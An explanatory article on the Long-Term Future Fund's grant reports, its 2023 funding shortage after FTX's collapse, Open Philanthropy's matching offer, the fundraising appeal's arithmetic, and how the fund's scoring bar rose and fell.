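# The Long-Term Future Fund's Grant Reports and Its 2023 Funding Shortage

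## What is the Long-Term Future Fund, and what has it published about its decisions?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that made small grants to people working to reduce global catastrophic risks, mainly those from advanced AI. It started in 2017, and its managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it. Its money came from one large foundation and many individual donors, a good number of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The fund belonged to the movement's longtermist wing, which gives great weight to the far future.

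In 2023 the LTFF ran short of money. Its managers said so publicly, raised their standard for grants, and published a series of documents on what they were funding and turning away. Those documents bear on which AI safety projects worth funding went without a grant, and on how the fund's standard and grants changed.

### Who ran it, and whom it paid

EA Funds, the organisation that housed the LTFF, also ran three other funds: one for animal welfare, one for global health and development, and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which was for building up effective altruism itself. Caleb Parikh led EA Funds and was its only full-time employee in the summer of 2023. Most of the fund managers, who judged applications, had other jobs. Asya Bergal chaired the LTFF while working for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that supplied much of the LTFF's money. Oliver Habryka ran the organisation behind LessWrong,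 a forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. Linchuan Zhang was a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, and Lawrence Chan worked on safety standards for AI companies at a group called ARC Evals.

Zhang, who posts online as Linch, and Parikh, who posts as calebp, wrote much of what the fund published. Linch (2023) defended the part-time arrangement, arguing that grantmaking provides very little feedback, so people who spend their week on research or policy will judge proposals better than full-time grantmakers would. The arrangement also made the fund's decisions depend unusually heavily on a few people's opinions. Parikh acknowledged this in the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, which appears under 11 August 2026 on the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) page. He explained that he would not give the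 fund's name to a new team because its track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a narrower remit.

Anyone could apply to the LTFF at any time through an open form. The fund specialised in early-stage projects and left established organisations largely to other funders. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and funded 263 of them for about $9.1 million, an average of $34,600 each, according to its own account of August 2023. A reader of that account asked which definition of "global catastrophic risk" the fund used. The reply was that it had no specific one in mind, but in practice cared most about existential risks, meaning those that threaten human extinction or something comparably final. Its main focus was AI, followed by pandemics and engineered pathogens. A few grants went to less closely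 related subjects, such as forecasting.

The typical grant was a stipend for one person to live on while doing research or learning enough to start, but grants varied widely. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists $23,544 to Daniel Filan for twelve more episodes of his podcast interviewing AI safety researchers, and $100,000 to Vanessa Kosoy, half of her stipend for two years of mathematical work on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want). One of the largest grants was $316,000 for SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that paired new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. At the low end, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes $1,500 for Joshua Clymer to rent processors for his first technical safety project, which led to a published paper and benchmark.

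### Its place among funders

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the dominant funder in this field and the LTFF's main institutional backer. Bergal and colleagues put its share of the fund's 2022 money at about 45%, while Linch put it at 40%. By August 2023 the two organisations had begun to separate. Open Philanthropy tried to find the best grants over decades, while the LTFF generally spent what it received within months and did not save from one year to the next.

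The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose best-known donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, used a procedure called the S-Process, in which evaluators rank projects, each funder decides how far to defer to each evaluator, and funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Lightspeed Grants, which was new in 2023, used the same procedure. LTFF donors, by contrast, gave to a common pool, and the fund managers decided how to spend it.

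Manifund was also new. It grew out of Manifold Markets, a forecasting company whose three founders the LTFF had supported with $200,000 in early 2022. In the fund's question-and-answer thread of September 2023, Linch told donors that Manifund was faster than the LTFF, and that the LTFF's slowness had been a key reason for setting it up. The LTFF's median response time was then about a month, and its average about two months. One participant argued that a fund that could not answer people on time was failing at its basic job. Zhang called this very fair, but Parikh said he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and another grantmaker, Longview, and thought the LTFF compared well with them.

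The Long-Term Future Fund believed that it had made more small grants in the year to March 2023 than any other funder with longtermist or effective altruist motives. That is plausible, since few others took open applications for sums this small, but it is the fund's own estimate, and Parikh said in the September thread that he had found it hard to learn how much the other funders had given over a similar period. Even the fund's own total for 2022 varies between sources. Linch gave about $10 million in the thread and $12 million in the funding appeal a few days earlier. The lower figure fits better with the payout report by Bergal and colleagues, who count $12.16 million paid out over the sixteen months from January 2022 to April 2023 and put spending in March and April 2023 at roughly $1 million a month.

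### The collapse of FTX

The FTX Future Fund, a rich new funder, opened in February 2022 and supported much the same work as the LTFF, including small projects by individuals. Its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and his colleagues. FTX was among the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, but in early November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and it could not pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

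The field lost a major donor in a week, and people who had counted on its grants had to look elsewhere. Bergal and colleagues report that the LTFF raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available for long-term-future projects overall. In the same report, Habryka wrote that "a pretty enormous number of good projects" could no longer operate at their previous stipend levels, and wondered whether the fund should pay people less and accept losing some of them.

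Zhang's notes on the Manifold grant show how the loss of funding changed his view of one decision. He recommended the $200,000 to back a capable software team, and later felt really good about the decision. In June 2023 he was less sure, even though the team had performed at or somewhat above his expectations. So much effective altruist funding had disappeared that he thought the same $200,000 was arguably much more costly than it had been a year before. The money could now have gone to better alternatives.

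### The terms the documents use

Fund managers gave each application a numerical score, and the average had to exceed a threshold called the funding bar. The bar rose when less money came in and could drop when more did, which allowed the fund to support lower-ranked applications.

A marginal grant is one the fund would make if it had slightly more money, or drop first if it had slightly less. The best work usually gets funded anyway, so an extra donation pays for a marginal grant, which will look less impressive than the projects a fund chooses to show off. This matters to donors because, as the Long-Term Future Fund pointed out, people often assume that their gift pays for a charity's average work, or even its best.

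A narrowly rejected grant is an application that scored just below the fund's bar at the time. That bar changed, and in 2024 Zhang and colleagues told donors that the fund would now narrowly accept the kind of applications it had narrowly rejected a few months earlier.

The fund's payout reports are its periodic accounts of the grants it made. The fund also desk-rejects some applications, meaning that it refuses them at first sight, without a full evaluation. Zhang and colleagues count 825 applications from May 2023 to March 2024, of which 153 were desk-rejected. The fund approved 159, so its acceptance rate was 19.3% of all applications, or 23.7% of the 672 that were not desk-rejected. Anyone comparing acceptance rates between years has to use the same kind of total for both.

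The other distinction is between money recommended and money paid out. Fund managers recommend a grant when they approve it, and the transfer may come months later. In the report for 2022 and early 2023, they had recommended $13.0 million and paid $12.16 million (the page's heading gives a third figure, $12.6 million, for total grants). The difference between recommended and paid includes $220,000 for a year of alignment research by Alexander Turner, which the fund had approved but not yet paid when Habryka wrote it up. Over the following eleven months, the fund managers recommended $6.29 million and paid $5.36 million.

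### What the fund published

Seven documents carry most of the evidence. In date order:

- The April 2023 payout report, by Bergal and colleagues, covers January 2022 to April 2023. It gives totals, lists grants, and adds longer write-ups in which individual fund managers explain their reasoning, sometimes against their own taste: Habryka disagreed with much of Turner's research direction and still counted the grants to him among the fund's best in recent years. The report has the date 1 April 2023 but cites the fund's reserves as of 3 July, so it must have come out in the summer.
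- In August 2023 Zhang and Parikh posted *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, which sets out invented but representative grants in tiers, according to how much money the fund might raise over six months. They made the examples by altering and blending real applications.
- Linch and calebp (2023), in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, asked the public for money on 29 August 2023, on behalf of both the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund. The appeal contains the fund's estimate of its shortfall, and an update of 13 September on what had come in.
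- The question-and-answer thread ran on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, in early September 2023. Several fund managers answered in their own names and did not always agree.
- On 16 November 2023 calebp (2023), in *Some more marginal Long-Term Future Fund grants*, published a list of fictional grants that had fallen just short of the bar. Each one draws on between one and three real applications.
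- The payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, by Zhang and colleagues, has the same form as its predecessor. The date on it is 1 April 2024, though the text mentions Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration that the AI company Anthropic released that May.
- The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* appeared on 29 November 2024, according to the EA Forum's *Marginal Funding Week* page. It describes nine fictionalised applications from the previous six months that the fund had narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected, without indicating which were which. A reader complained about exactly this in the comments.

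The payout reports record real grants, and a reader can look up most of the recipients by name, but the reports are incomplete. In the first, 52 grantees with grants totaling $1.41 million asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. In the second, 13 grantees with about $530,000 did the same, and another 25, with about $790,000, appear anonymously. Zhang, who had become less fond of anonymous grants, suspected that some people asked for privacy only because having a public funder can be annoying.

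The three lists of fictional grants describe applications at or below the bar, but the examples are so thoroughly disguised that nobody outside the fund can trace one back to an applicant and find out whether the work went ahead anyway. All three lists also end by asking for donations, which gave Zhang and Parikh a reason to choose cases that donors would be sorry to see refused. For the August list, however, they say they drew the underlying applications at random from each tier before rewriting them.

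## Why did the fund run short of money in 2023?

The LTFF was already spending well beyond its income before 2023. In a footnote to the August appeal, Linch (2023) wrote that the fund received $7.4 million in donations in 2022 and paid out $12 million. He gave a lower figure for payouts in the question-and-answer thread, about $10 million, but even that exceeds donations by about $2.6 million. The difference must have come from money the fund already held, and because it did not save from one year to the next, it could not keep this up for long.

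By 3 July 2023, the fund's reserves were down to $992,870.53, according to Bergal and colleagues. It had spent about $1 million a month that spring, so it had enough for about another month at that rate, and new donations were bringing in only about $100,000 a month. The bank balance made the fund look better off than it was. When a donor pointed to $2 million in the bank, Zhang replied that the account did hold $1.8 million, but that the fund had already promised a number of grants it had not yet paid.

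The shortage meant delays for applicants. Linch Zhang explained in September that the fund was holding applications that were above its old bar but below its new one, in case more money arrived, and was trying to refer them to other grantmakers in the meantime. Someone who had applied at the end of April said in the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, the forum copy of the payout report, that they had emailed twice over four months without a reply.

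### Falling donations and a growing fund

Zhang and Parikh suggested two reasons for the drop in donations. The collapse of FTX had left other longtermist organisations short of money, so more of them were asking the same donors for help. Many of those donors also held tech shares or cryptocurrencies, which had done badly over the previous year. Both explanations are plausible, but they were guesses, and the appeal cites no survey of donors to support them.

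At least one potential donor, a LessWrong user called sapphire, held back for a different reason. Sapphire wrote that they would have sent $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they had not been worried that AI safety work was a front for making AI more capable. With Open Philanthropy's match, the fund would have received $900,000 to $1.2 million.

The fund had also put little effort into asking for money. Parikh estimated that EA Funds spent roughly a hundred times as long evaluating grants as fundraising, and thought it should fundraise more. Earlier in the summer, Zhang had advised prospective LTFF donors to wait until the fund had published its upcoming announcements. He wanted them to have the facts before deciding, but this can't have helped the fund's income in the meantime.

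The appeal also stressed that Open Philanthropy had stopped guaranteeing the fund any money. Instead, it would give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. This made the LTFF's income much less certain, though not obviously smaller. Open Philanthropy had given about $3 million in 2022 (40% of $7.4 million). If other donors kept giving at their mid-2023 rate, the match would bring in $1.4 million over six months, nearly the same pace as in 2022.

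By the fund's own numbers, the fall in donations from everyone other than Open Philanthropy contributed more to the shortage than Open Philanthropy's switch to matching. These other donors gave about $4.4 million in 2022, or nearly $370,000 a month, and by mid-2023 they were giving less than a third of that. Some of the fall is probably seasonal, since many people give in December, and the comparison with matching leaves out whatever Open Philanthropy might have granted in 2023 on the old terms.

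The fund's grantmaking had also become far more expensive. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023) recalls that the fund received 211 applications in 2020 and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. Donations of $100,000 a month would have paid for nearly all of those grants. As chair, Bergal replaced three fixed rounds a year with an application form open to anyone at any time, and in the year to March 2023 the fund gave away seven times as much as in 2020.

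FTX's collapse then increased applications further. Bergal found that each decision became harder and more important, because applicants had fewer other sources of funding, and at least one fund manager was overwhelmingly busy dealing with the aftermath.

### Why the fund and Open Philanthropy separated

By 2023 the boundary between EA Funds and Open Philanthropy was unclear. Bergal had become chair of the LTFF in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy two months later. Max Daniel, who chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund, joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Claire Zabel supervised both of them there. She also sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that legally housed EA Funds, and regularly met Parikh to advise him on running EA Funds. Open Philanthropy paid all of EA Funds' operating costs, in addition to its grants to the two funds.

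Open Philanthropy's staff proposed the separation earlier in 2023, and Parikh worked out the details with them. He said both sides had become more interested in having an independent funder since the FTX Future Fund closed. With that fund gone, many small projects depended on Open Philanthropy directly or on a fund that it largely paid for, and people who disagreed with Open Philanthropy had reason to keep quiet. Parikh also wanted EA Funds to feel less beholden to its main backer and to be free to pursue work that Open Philanthropy thought less promising.

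According to Linch, Open Philanthropy wanted fewer entanglements partly so that trouble at one organisation would not damage the other's reputation. Zabel added that the two funds should depend less on Open Philanthropy's opinion of them, and that the match was meant to amplify the judgement of other people who had looked at the funds and liked them. She warned donors not to take the match as a strong endorsement. Open Philanthropy would not match anyone who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year combined, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field, because doing so might only make the funds dependent on another large backer.

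Both chairs agreed to step down, Daniel on 2 August and Bergal in October, and Parikh would report to a different member of the Effective Ventures board. Zhang did not expect the LTFF's outlook to change much as a result, but thought the fund would be a bit less likely to repeat Open Philanthropy's mistakes.

The fund was losing its chair just as it ran out of money, and the shortage made her harder to replace. Zhang pointed out that a good candidate would have other valuable things to do, and would want some assurance that the fund would give away enough money to justify the time. Many candidates would also want a guaranteed salary. He also thought grant applicants would eventually stop applying to a fund that might not be able to pay them.

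In the comments under the appeal, Parikh took Open Philanthropy's past grants and its offer to match donations as some evidence that it valued the fund. A commenter replied that Open Philanthropy seemed to want to give less in future, and doubted that independence was the only reason. Open Philanthropy had recently raised its standard for longtermist grants, and about half of its earlier grants would have failed the new one. The commenter suggested that the LTFF might no longer meet the standard either, and that the match might be a polite way to end support, like the large final grant Open Philanthropy made when it spun off its criminal justice work.

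Zabel's account is consistent with both readings. She thought the funds had reasonable processes and had supported projects that often seemed valuable, but she wanted to save Open Philanthropy's money for the projects it thought best.

The match changed what a donation achieved, though by less than "2:1" suggests. Under the old arrangement, an extra $1 from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to give the fund $1 less and spend it elsewhere. Under the match, the same $1 brought in another $2. But Zabel said that Open Philanthropy would probably have used the matching money for other longtermist grants, so the value of the match depended on how good those grants would have been. If a dollar spent by Open Philanthropy does *v* times as much good as a dollar spent by the LTFF, then a matched dollar does as much good as 1 + 2(1 − *v*) unmatched ones. A participant in the discussion calculated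 that a matched donation does 1.2 times as much good as an unmatched one if *v* is 0.9, and 2.8 times as much if *v* is 0.1.

### How the appeal arrived at its target

Zhang set out the fund's needs for the next six months as follows.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants, at $1 million a month | $6.0 million |
| The LTFF's share of EA Funds' running costs | $0.2 million |
| **Total need** | **$6.2 million** |
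| Donations expected without an appeal | $0.7 million |
| Open Philanthropy's match on those donations | $1.4 million |
| **Expected income** | **$2.1 million** |
| **Shortfall** | **$4.1 million** |

The match was limited to $3.5 million, so the fund could not close its $4.1 million gap by raising a third of it and having the match cover the rest. The donations it already expected would use up $1.4 million of the match. Another $1.05 million in donations would unlock the remaining $2.1 million, for a total of $3.15 million. Donors would have to give the last $0.95 million without a match. The appeal's target was therefore an extra $2 million, or about $2.7 million including the donations already expected. There was a separate target of $1.7 million for the EA Infrastructure Fund.

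Parikh had given a lower estimate when EA Funds announced the match. He put the LTFF's shortfall at $3.84 million and thought $1.27 million in extra donations would cover it. He divided the shortfall by three, but his plan needed almost $4 million in matching money, which exceeded the limit. With the limit applied, his figures give about $1.8 million in extra donations, and adding $200,000 for running costs gives the $2 million in the appeal.

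The payout report and the August list of marginal grants used a slightly lower target than the appeal's $1 million a month, or $12 million a year. Bergal and colleagues aimed for $10 million a year, and Zhang and Parikh for $5 million over six months, which is the same rate. The difference matters little because expected income was only $2.1 million, far below either target.

The $1 million a month figure is more debatable. It was roughly what the fund would spend if it paid for every application above the bar it had used since November 2022. Bergal had set that bar after looking at how much money the whole longtermist field had and what the field was failing to fund. With a higher bar, fewer applications would have qualified and the shortfall would have been smaller. The shortfall was the extra money the fund needed to support every application above the bar it had chosen, and the organisation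 was in no danger of missing its own bills.

Zhang wrote that the fund's managers would have to think seriously about scaling it down or closing it if donations of $100,000 a month or less became normal. He did not think this very likely.

### What donors gave

By 13 September, two weeks after the appeal went out, the LTFF had received or been firmly promised about $1.1 million, which the match turned into $3.3 million. Zhang announced that the fund was "no longer very funding constrained" for the next six months, although it had barely half of what it had asked for. In the same update, he estimated that it could now spend $550,000 a month, $450,000 below its target, and said it could make good use of more. His description makes more sense as a comparison with August, because he estimated that the fund could now pay for everything in the $1 million tier of that month's list and about half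 of the $5 million tier.

Then donations slowed. By mid-November, when Parikh published his list of narrowly rejected grants, donors had given about $1.28 million of the $1.75 million that Open Philanthropy would match. That was only $180,000 more than in mid-September, or about $90,000 a month, which was roughly the old rate. Donations rose in December, as usual. On 21 December Zhang reported that they had reached the matching limit, about six weeks before the match was due to expire, although a few were not yet on the public dashboard. The EA Infrastructure Fund had by then drawn only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million in matching funds, and he did not expect it to reach the limit.

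A full match meant at least $5.25 million for the LTFF, about 85% of the need stated in the appeal. Zhang suspected in September that not all of this was extra money, because some regular donors had given earlier than usual to meet the fund's need and would have less to give later. The fund also did not return to spending $1 million a month. Payouts averaged a little under $490,000 a month from May 2023 to March 2024, based on figures from Zhang and colleagues.

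### Was $100 now worth $140 later?

Soon after the appeal came out, a reader asked how urgent it was, and whether $100 that day would be worth more to the fund than $105 a week later. Parikh guessed that $100 now was about as useful as $140 in three months, or something like $350 in six months, after the match had ended. He called these mostly gut impressions. Zhang thought that if the fund had said nothing until its normal appeal in November, he would have preferred an extra $10,000 now to $20,000 in December. But the public appeal had changed the situation, and he said he was confused about the right number.

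Most of Parikh's $350 comes from the match. A $100 donation in August put $300 into the fund, while a $350 donation after the match ended would put in $350. Leaving the match aside, he valued $300 now about the same as $350 in six months, a premium of around 17%. His premium for three months was 40%, with the match available at both dates, so he apparently placed a smaller premium on avoiding the longer wait. This could be right if he expected the fund to have enough money just after its year-end donations and be short again by the spring. The two premiums may also have come from rough guesses that were inconsistent.

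One commenter doubted even the three-month figure, which amounted to interest of 160% a year, or over 280% with compounding. If money now were worth so much more than money later, the commenter argued, somebody would be borrowing, or regular donors would be giving earlier. Another participant replied that donors first had to hear about the problem, and that they were hearing about it through the appeal.

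A donor did then offer what was in effect a loan. They would give to the LTFF immediately if 120% of the sum went to the Animal Welfare Fund in December. The 20% premium was half of Parikh's. Zhang was grateful but put off the decision until around 20 September. He would reconsider the offer if, by then, the fund was still badly short, had firmer promises of year-end money and had found no cheaper loan.

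The longest argument was about paying grants in instalments. The commenter who had questioned the 40% noticed that many of the grants on the August list were stipends for six to twelve months, and suggested that the fund could pay half of each now and the rest in three months, once the large donors' money had arrived. If waiting really made money so much cheaper, the commenter would rather see fourteen researchers paid in this awkward way than ten of similar quality paid up front.

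Zhang thought that giving researchers only three months' money would be hard on them. Living on a twelve-month grant was already difficult, and with three months' money many would spend much of that time looking for their next job. Most could earn more elsewhere, and some would leave for companies or universities. A project leader could hardly hire anyone on those terms, and Zhang was not sure it was possible to fund a graduate student for part of a semester.

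His other objection was that the $140 did not exist yet. In practice, he said, the fund was choosing between $100,000 it knew about and $140,000 that a donor might be thinking of giving later but had not mentioned to anyone. If a donor made a firm promise, the fund could borrow against it or plan around it, and he invited large donors who were thinking of giving later to get in touch. The commenter accepted this and replied that it was a very different question from the one Parikh had answered.

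This doesn't fully answer the proposal, because the fund had some idea of how much money was coming. Zhang had said that a November appeal would probably raise $1 million to $2 million from year-end budgets, or $3 million to $5.5 million with the match, and one reader thought it entirely reasonable to borrow $300,000 against that. Zhang was cautious because, if he was right about the donors, they should also respond to the August appeal. If they didn't, he would have to lower his forecast for December. That was a good reason to wait a few weeks before borrowing, but less clearly a reason to rule out instalments once the money had started to arrive, especially for people who would rather have three months' pay than none.

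### The fund's income and organisation after 2023

The match was temporary, and the fund's managers needed donors beyond effective altruism. In December 2023 they launched the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, or ARM Fund, for people worried about AI but with no particular interest in longtermism. Much the same people were behind both funds. ARM Fund's *Grants* page from that time lists grants the team had recommended at the LTFF, since the new fund had not made any yet, and *Our grantmaking process* describes the same method of scoring applications. Parikh, who already ran EA Funds, took over as chair of the LTFF.

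The LTFF kept asking for money. In its November 2024 list of borderline applications, it told donors that more funding would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality.

In 2025 the fund changed its legal home because Effective Ventures, which housed it, was winding down. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* announced that EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the movement's main community-building organisation, would leave Effective Ventures together and that EA Funds would become part of CEA, with a target date of 1 July. CEA had founded EA Funds in 2017 and run it until 2020. The move stopped payments to new grantees from 1 June to 31 July, and anyone who applied after 9 May had to wait until August at the earliest.

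Caleb and colleagues said that Open Philanthropy still did not fund EA Funds' grantmaking and that they did not expect this to change. However, it was still contributing to the running costs, two years after Zhang had proposed that LTFF donors pay about $400,000 a year towards them. The announcement acknowledged that the merger also raised a new question about independence, since projects that competed with CEA might find it harder to get money from a fund that CEA now owned.

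The Long-Term Future Fund still had about $3.7 million when its managers decided to close it in August 2026, nearly four times its reserves in July 2023. Parikh explained that other grantmakers were now making many small AI safety grants, and that funders were working out how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. He and his colleagues also had other work they thought was more valuable. Some of the grants he was most excited about, such as those to individuals, to for-profit companies or for work close to policy, caused CEA legal trouble out of proportion to their size. Over time he had found himself avoiding applications that would be difficult for CEA to handle.

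About $2.8 million of the balance was to go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects. Much of that would pass through Lightcone Commons, a new platform Habryka had started where several funders choose projects together. The other $0.9 million or so would help start the Transformative AI Fund.

The announcements of 2025 and 2026 do not give the LTFF's yearly donations, so it is hard to say how far its income recovered after the match ended. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, reports that the LTFF has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. About half of that money went out from January 2022 to March 2024. Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, was already asking for donations because he thought the field could use several times the roughly $1 million he was starting with.

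## How does the fund set its bar, and how far did it rise after FTX collapsed?

The fund's bar was an average score of 2.0, on a scale from -5 to +5, until November 2022, when FTX collapsed. By August 2023 it had risen to 2.9. What that rise meant for an applicant depends on how the managers scored, and their scoring was less precise than the decimals suggest.

### How an application got its score

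Each application went first to one fund manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its likely benefits and drawbacks against its cost and gave it a score. Other managers could then add their own scores. The Long-Term Future Fund made the grant if the average score was above the bar.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the principal investigator gives an application 4 and two colleagues give it 2 each, for an average of 2.67. The application would pass in June 2023, when the bar was 2.5, but fail in August, when the bar was 2.9. If the principal investigator had given it 5, the average would have been 3.0 and it would have passed both times.

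In Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, one fund manager said that about two or three people scored each application. Another added that the number was higher when an application was near the bar or a wrong decision would be costly. According to a third answer, though, the team had so many applications that one manager evaluated the vast majority alone, and the chair then quickly checked the result. These answers are compatible if the chair counts as the second scorer. But with two scorers, a one-point change in one person's score moves the average by half a point, which is more than the entire rise from 2.5 to 2.9.

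Zero was supposed to mean that a grant would do as much good as burning the money, and a negative score that the project would do harm, leaving its cost aside. Managers did not all use the scale this way. One said in the comments on the August list that they usually gave a low positive score to a grant that seemed slightly but not worryingly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote them. Another gave a negative score in such cases but offered to change or delete it if others felt strongly. If two colleagues both give 4 and a doubtful third manager gives 0.5, following the first approach, the average is 2.83. If the third manager instead gives -1, following the second, the average is 2.33. With the bar at 2.5, the application passes in the first case and fails in the second, unless the manager withdraws the negative vote.

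Managers scored applications most carefully near the bar. If an application was obviously good or obviously bad, they saw little reason to decide whether it deserved a 3.4 or a 3.9. They were mainly judging how likely it was to pass, and did not try to track how much good each dollar would do. Scores were therefore not necessarily proportional to a project's value, so a rise in the bar from 2.0 to 2.9 doesn't mean that grants had to be 45% better.

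The bar also differed somewhat by subject. During the shortage of September 2023, the managers decided to give nearly all of the money to alignment, which put work on pandemics at a disadvantage regardless of its score. The following year, Zhang and colleagues announced a stricter standard for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a neural network works by analyzing its internal parts. Other funders and employers had become interested in the field, partly because of work by the fund's own grantees, and the managers wanted to encourage other approaches.

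### When the managers disagreed

The $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development was a split decision. The nonprofit had built or maintained about fifteen projects for people interested in AI safety, including a map of the field and a website answering common questions. It wanted to pay the equivalent of one and a quarter full-time staff for a year. Bryce Robertson was already volunteering full-time on the projects and hoped to make this a paid job. About $66,000 was for stipends, and the rest for software, web domains and other costs.

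The principal investigator strongly supported it. Two other managers looked at it in detail and were not convinced it met the bar. Some managers thought the group was doing too many things at once and doubted the quality of the results. They also worried that people who first encountered AI safety through these websites might be unimpressed by the whole field.

Habryka was excited about the grant, though not about any one of the projects. He had heard from many people the group had helped, and he thought good infrastructure work often consists of a lot of help that is hard to see from outside. He gave the example of plex, one of the group's leaders, who helped moderate the online community around Robert Miles, an AI safety video maker. The managers voted on the grant and it passed. Zhang and colleagues do not give the individual scores or say which month's bar the grant had to beat.

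The fund generally leaned towards making a grant if one manager was very excited about it and the others were more neutral. Zhang and colleagues connect this with hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts many disappointments for the sake of a few very large successes. A project with that potential may excite one person but look strange to most others, so requiring everyone to be comfortable with a grant would leave the fund with acceptable projects that excite no one.

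However, the rule makes most sense when the colleagues are merely unexcited, because then the worst likely outcome is some wasted money. In this case, some of them thought the project might put people off the field, which is a reason to take their doubts more seriously. The most enthusiastic person may also be the one who has made a mistake.

Averaging already gave extra weight to strong opinions, whether for or against a grant. Managers said in the September thread that they disagreed most about projects that could go very well or very badly, projects that might cause public embarrassment, and attempts to help people reason better instead of working directly on a technical problem. They also disagreed about how far to trust an applicant's references when nobody at the fund believed in the research. When a stipend was unusually high, they disagreed about both the particular applicant and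 principles such as fairness between grantees.

### How managers compared one grant with another

The fund's evaluators scored most grants without explicitly estimating costs and benefits. One manager guessed that they made such estimates for between 5% and 20% of grants. Another had worked out estimates for whole classes of grants, such as those for independent researchers or websites, and then used rough rules for individual applications.

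This second manager more often compared an application with a "breakeven" grant, one that was only just worth making. Suppose the breakeven grant costs $25,000 and an applicant wants $100,000. The manager asks whether the larger grant would do more good than four breakeven grants. If the applicant wants $37,500, the manager compares two such grants with three breakeven grants, to keep to whole numbers. This is quicker than estimating how much a grant reduces the risk of a catastrophe, and probably no less accurate, since nobody has good figures for that reduction.

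The fund reasoned the same way about Robert Miles's own grant of $121,575. Some managers thought his other projects were less valuable than his videos, but the principal investigator agreed to fund them because they still seemed significantly more valuable than the fund's marginal grants.

Because the fund considered cost, an applicant could sometimes clear the bar by asking for less. A reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's November 2023 list of near misses pointed out that a 20% cut in price raises the value per dollar by 25%, and asked whether the fund ever made such counter-offers. A fund manager replied that it did so fairly regularly, but that many applicants had other options that made a 20% cut unattractive. The same manager said that grants just above the bar looked much like the ones just below it. Quality had dropped sharply around the bar in the past, but it didn't that autumn,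 so moving the bar slightly changed the decision on projects of similar quality.

### Why the bar followed donations

The fund tried to spend evenly over a few months, but not over several years. If August brought unusually large donations, the managers might spread the money over September and October. If donations were unusually high for a whole year, they would look for more applications and lower the bar. In a year of low donations, they would raise the bar and send some applicants to other funders.

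The Long-Term Future Fund gave three reasons for not saving more:

- Its managers were not experts on when longtermist money does the most good, and were not trying to be. They preferred to leave this to donors, who could give when they thought the fund was the best use of their money and keep it when they didn't.
- The fund could not make aggressive investments. Money that sat in its bank account was likely to grow more slowly than it would with an individual or a large foundation.
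- Donors had complained in the past about funds that were slow to spend. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which used to run EA Funds, listed slow payment of grants as a recurring problem on its public page of mistakes.

The first two are good reasons for a fund not to hold a large endowment. They are less relevant to whether it should hold a reserve of, say, six months' spending, and applicants suffered because it didn't have one. The invented project that averaged 2.67 would have been funded in June 2023, put on hold or rejected in August, and had a good chance again the following spring, without any change in the project.

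Zhang and Parikh invited donors with strong opinions about the policy to share them, and said they might reconsider saving if the fund raised as much as $10 million in six months. By 2024 Zhang wanted institutional donors and larger individual donors, partly so that the fund could build a reserve that would last longer.

### The bar from 2022 to 2026

| Period | Funding bar | Reason |
|---|---|---|
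| Before November 2022 | 2.0 | Roughly in line with Open Philanthropy's |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | Less money across the longtermist field |
| August 2023 | 2.9 | The fund's own cash shortage |
| Around September 2023 | Peak, no figure published | The same shortage |
| Spring 2024 | About the early 2023 level, so about 2.5 | Donations and the match |

The bar may have peaked above 2.9. Zhang and colleagues recall that it rose "a few times" because the fund was short of cash and that it was highest around September, but the only figure from those months is from August.

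It is a little puzzling that the bar returned to its early 2023 level. In the spring of 2023, a bar of 2.5 cost the fund about $1 million a month. From May 2023 to March 2024 it paid out slightly less than half of that on average, yet by the end it could afford roughly the same bar. Spending may have been well above the average in the last few months, after the match brought in money. The fund may also have received fewer applications than in early 2023, or applications that were weaker or asked for less money. Or the managers may have started scoring more harshly, which would have made a 2.5 harder to get in 2024 than a year earlier.

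Zhang and colleagues expected the bar to be fairly stable after that, compared with 2023. They give no figure for it, and neither does the Long-Term Future Fund's November 2024 list, which describes its nine examples only as at or just below the current threshold. When Parikh announced in August 2026 that the fund was closing, he wrote that one advantage of the plan for the remaining money was that the managers did not need to lower the bar significantly to spend it. Most of the money was going through a process in which evaluators rank projects against each other, so projects would no longer have to reach a fixed score.

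### The first rise: less money for everyone

The rise of November 2022, as Bergal and colleagues explain it, answered a shortage across the whole field and not at the fund itself.

This makes sense if several funders have similar goals. Suppose one goes bankrupt and leaves a very good project without money, while another is still funding a mediocre one. The second funder can do more good by moving its money to the very good project, even if its own income has not changed. The LTFF was already following this logic to some degree in 2021 and 2022. Zhang recalled that it had tried to adopt a "shared longtermist bar", which in practice meant trying to match Open Philanthropy's bar.

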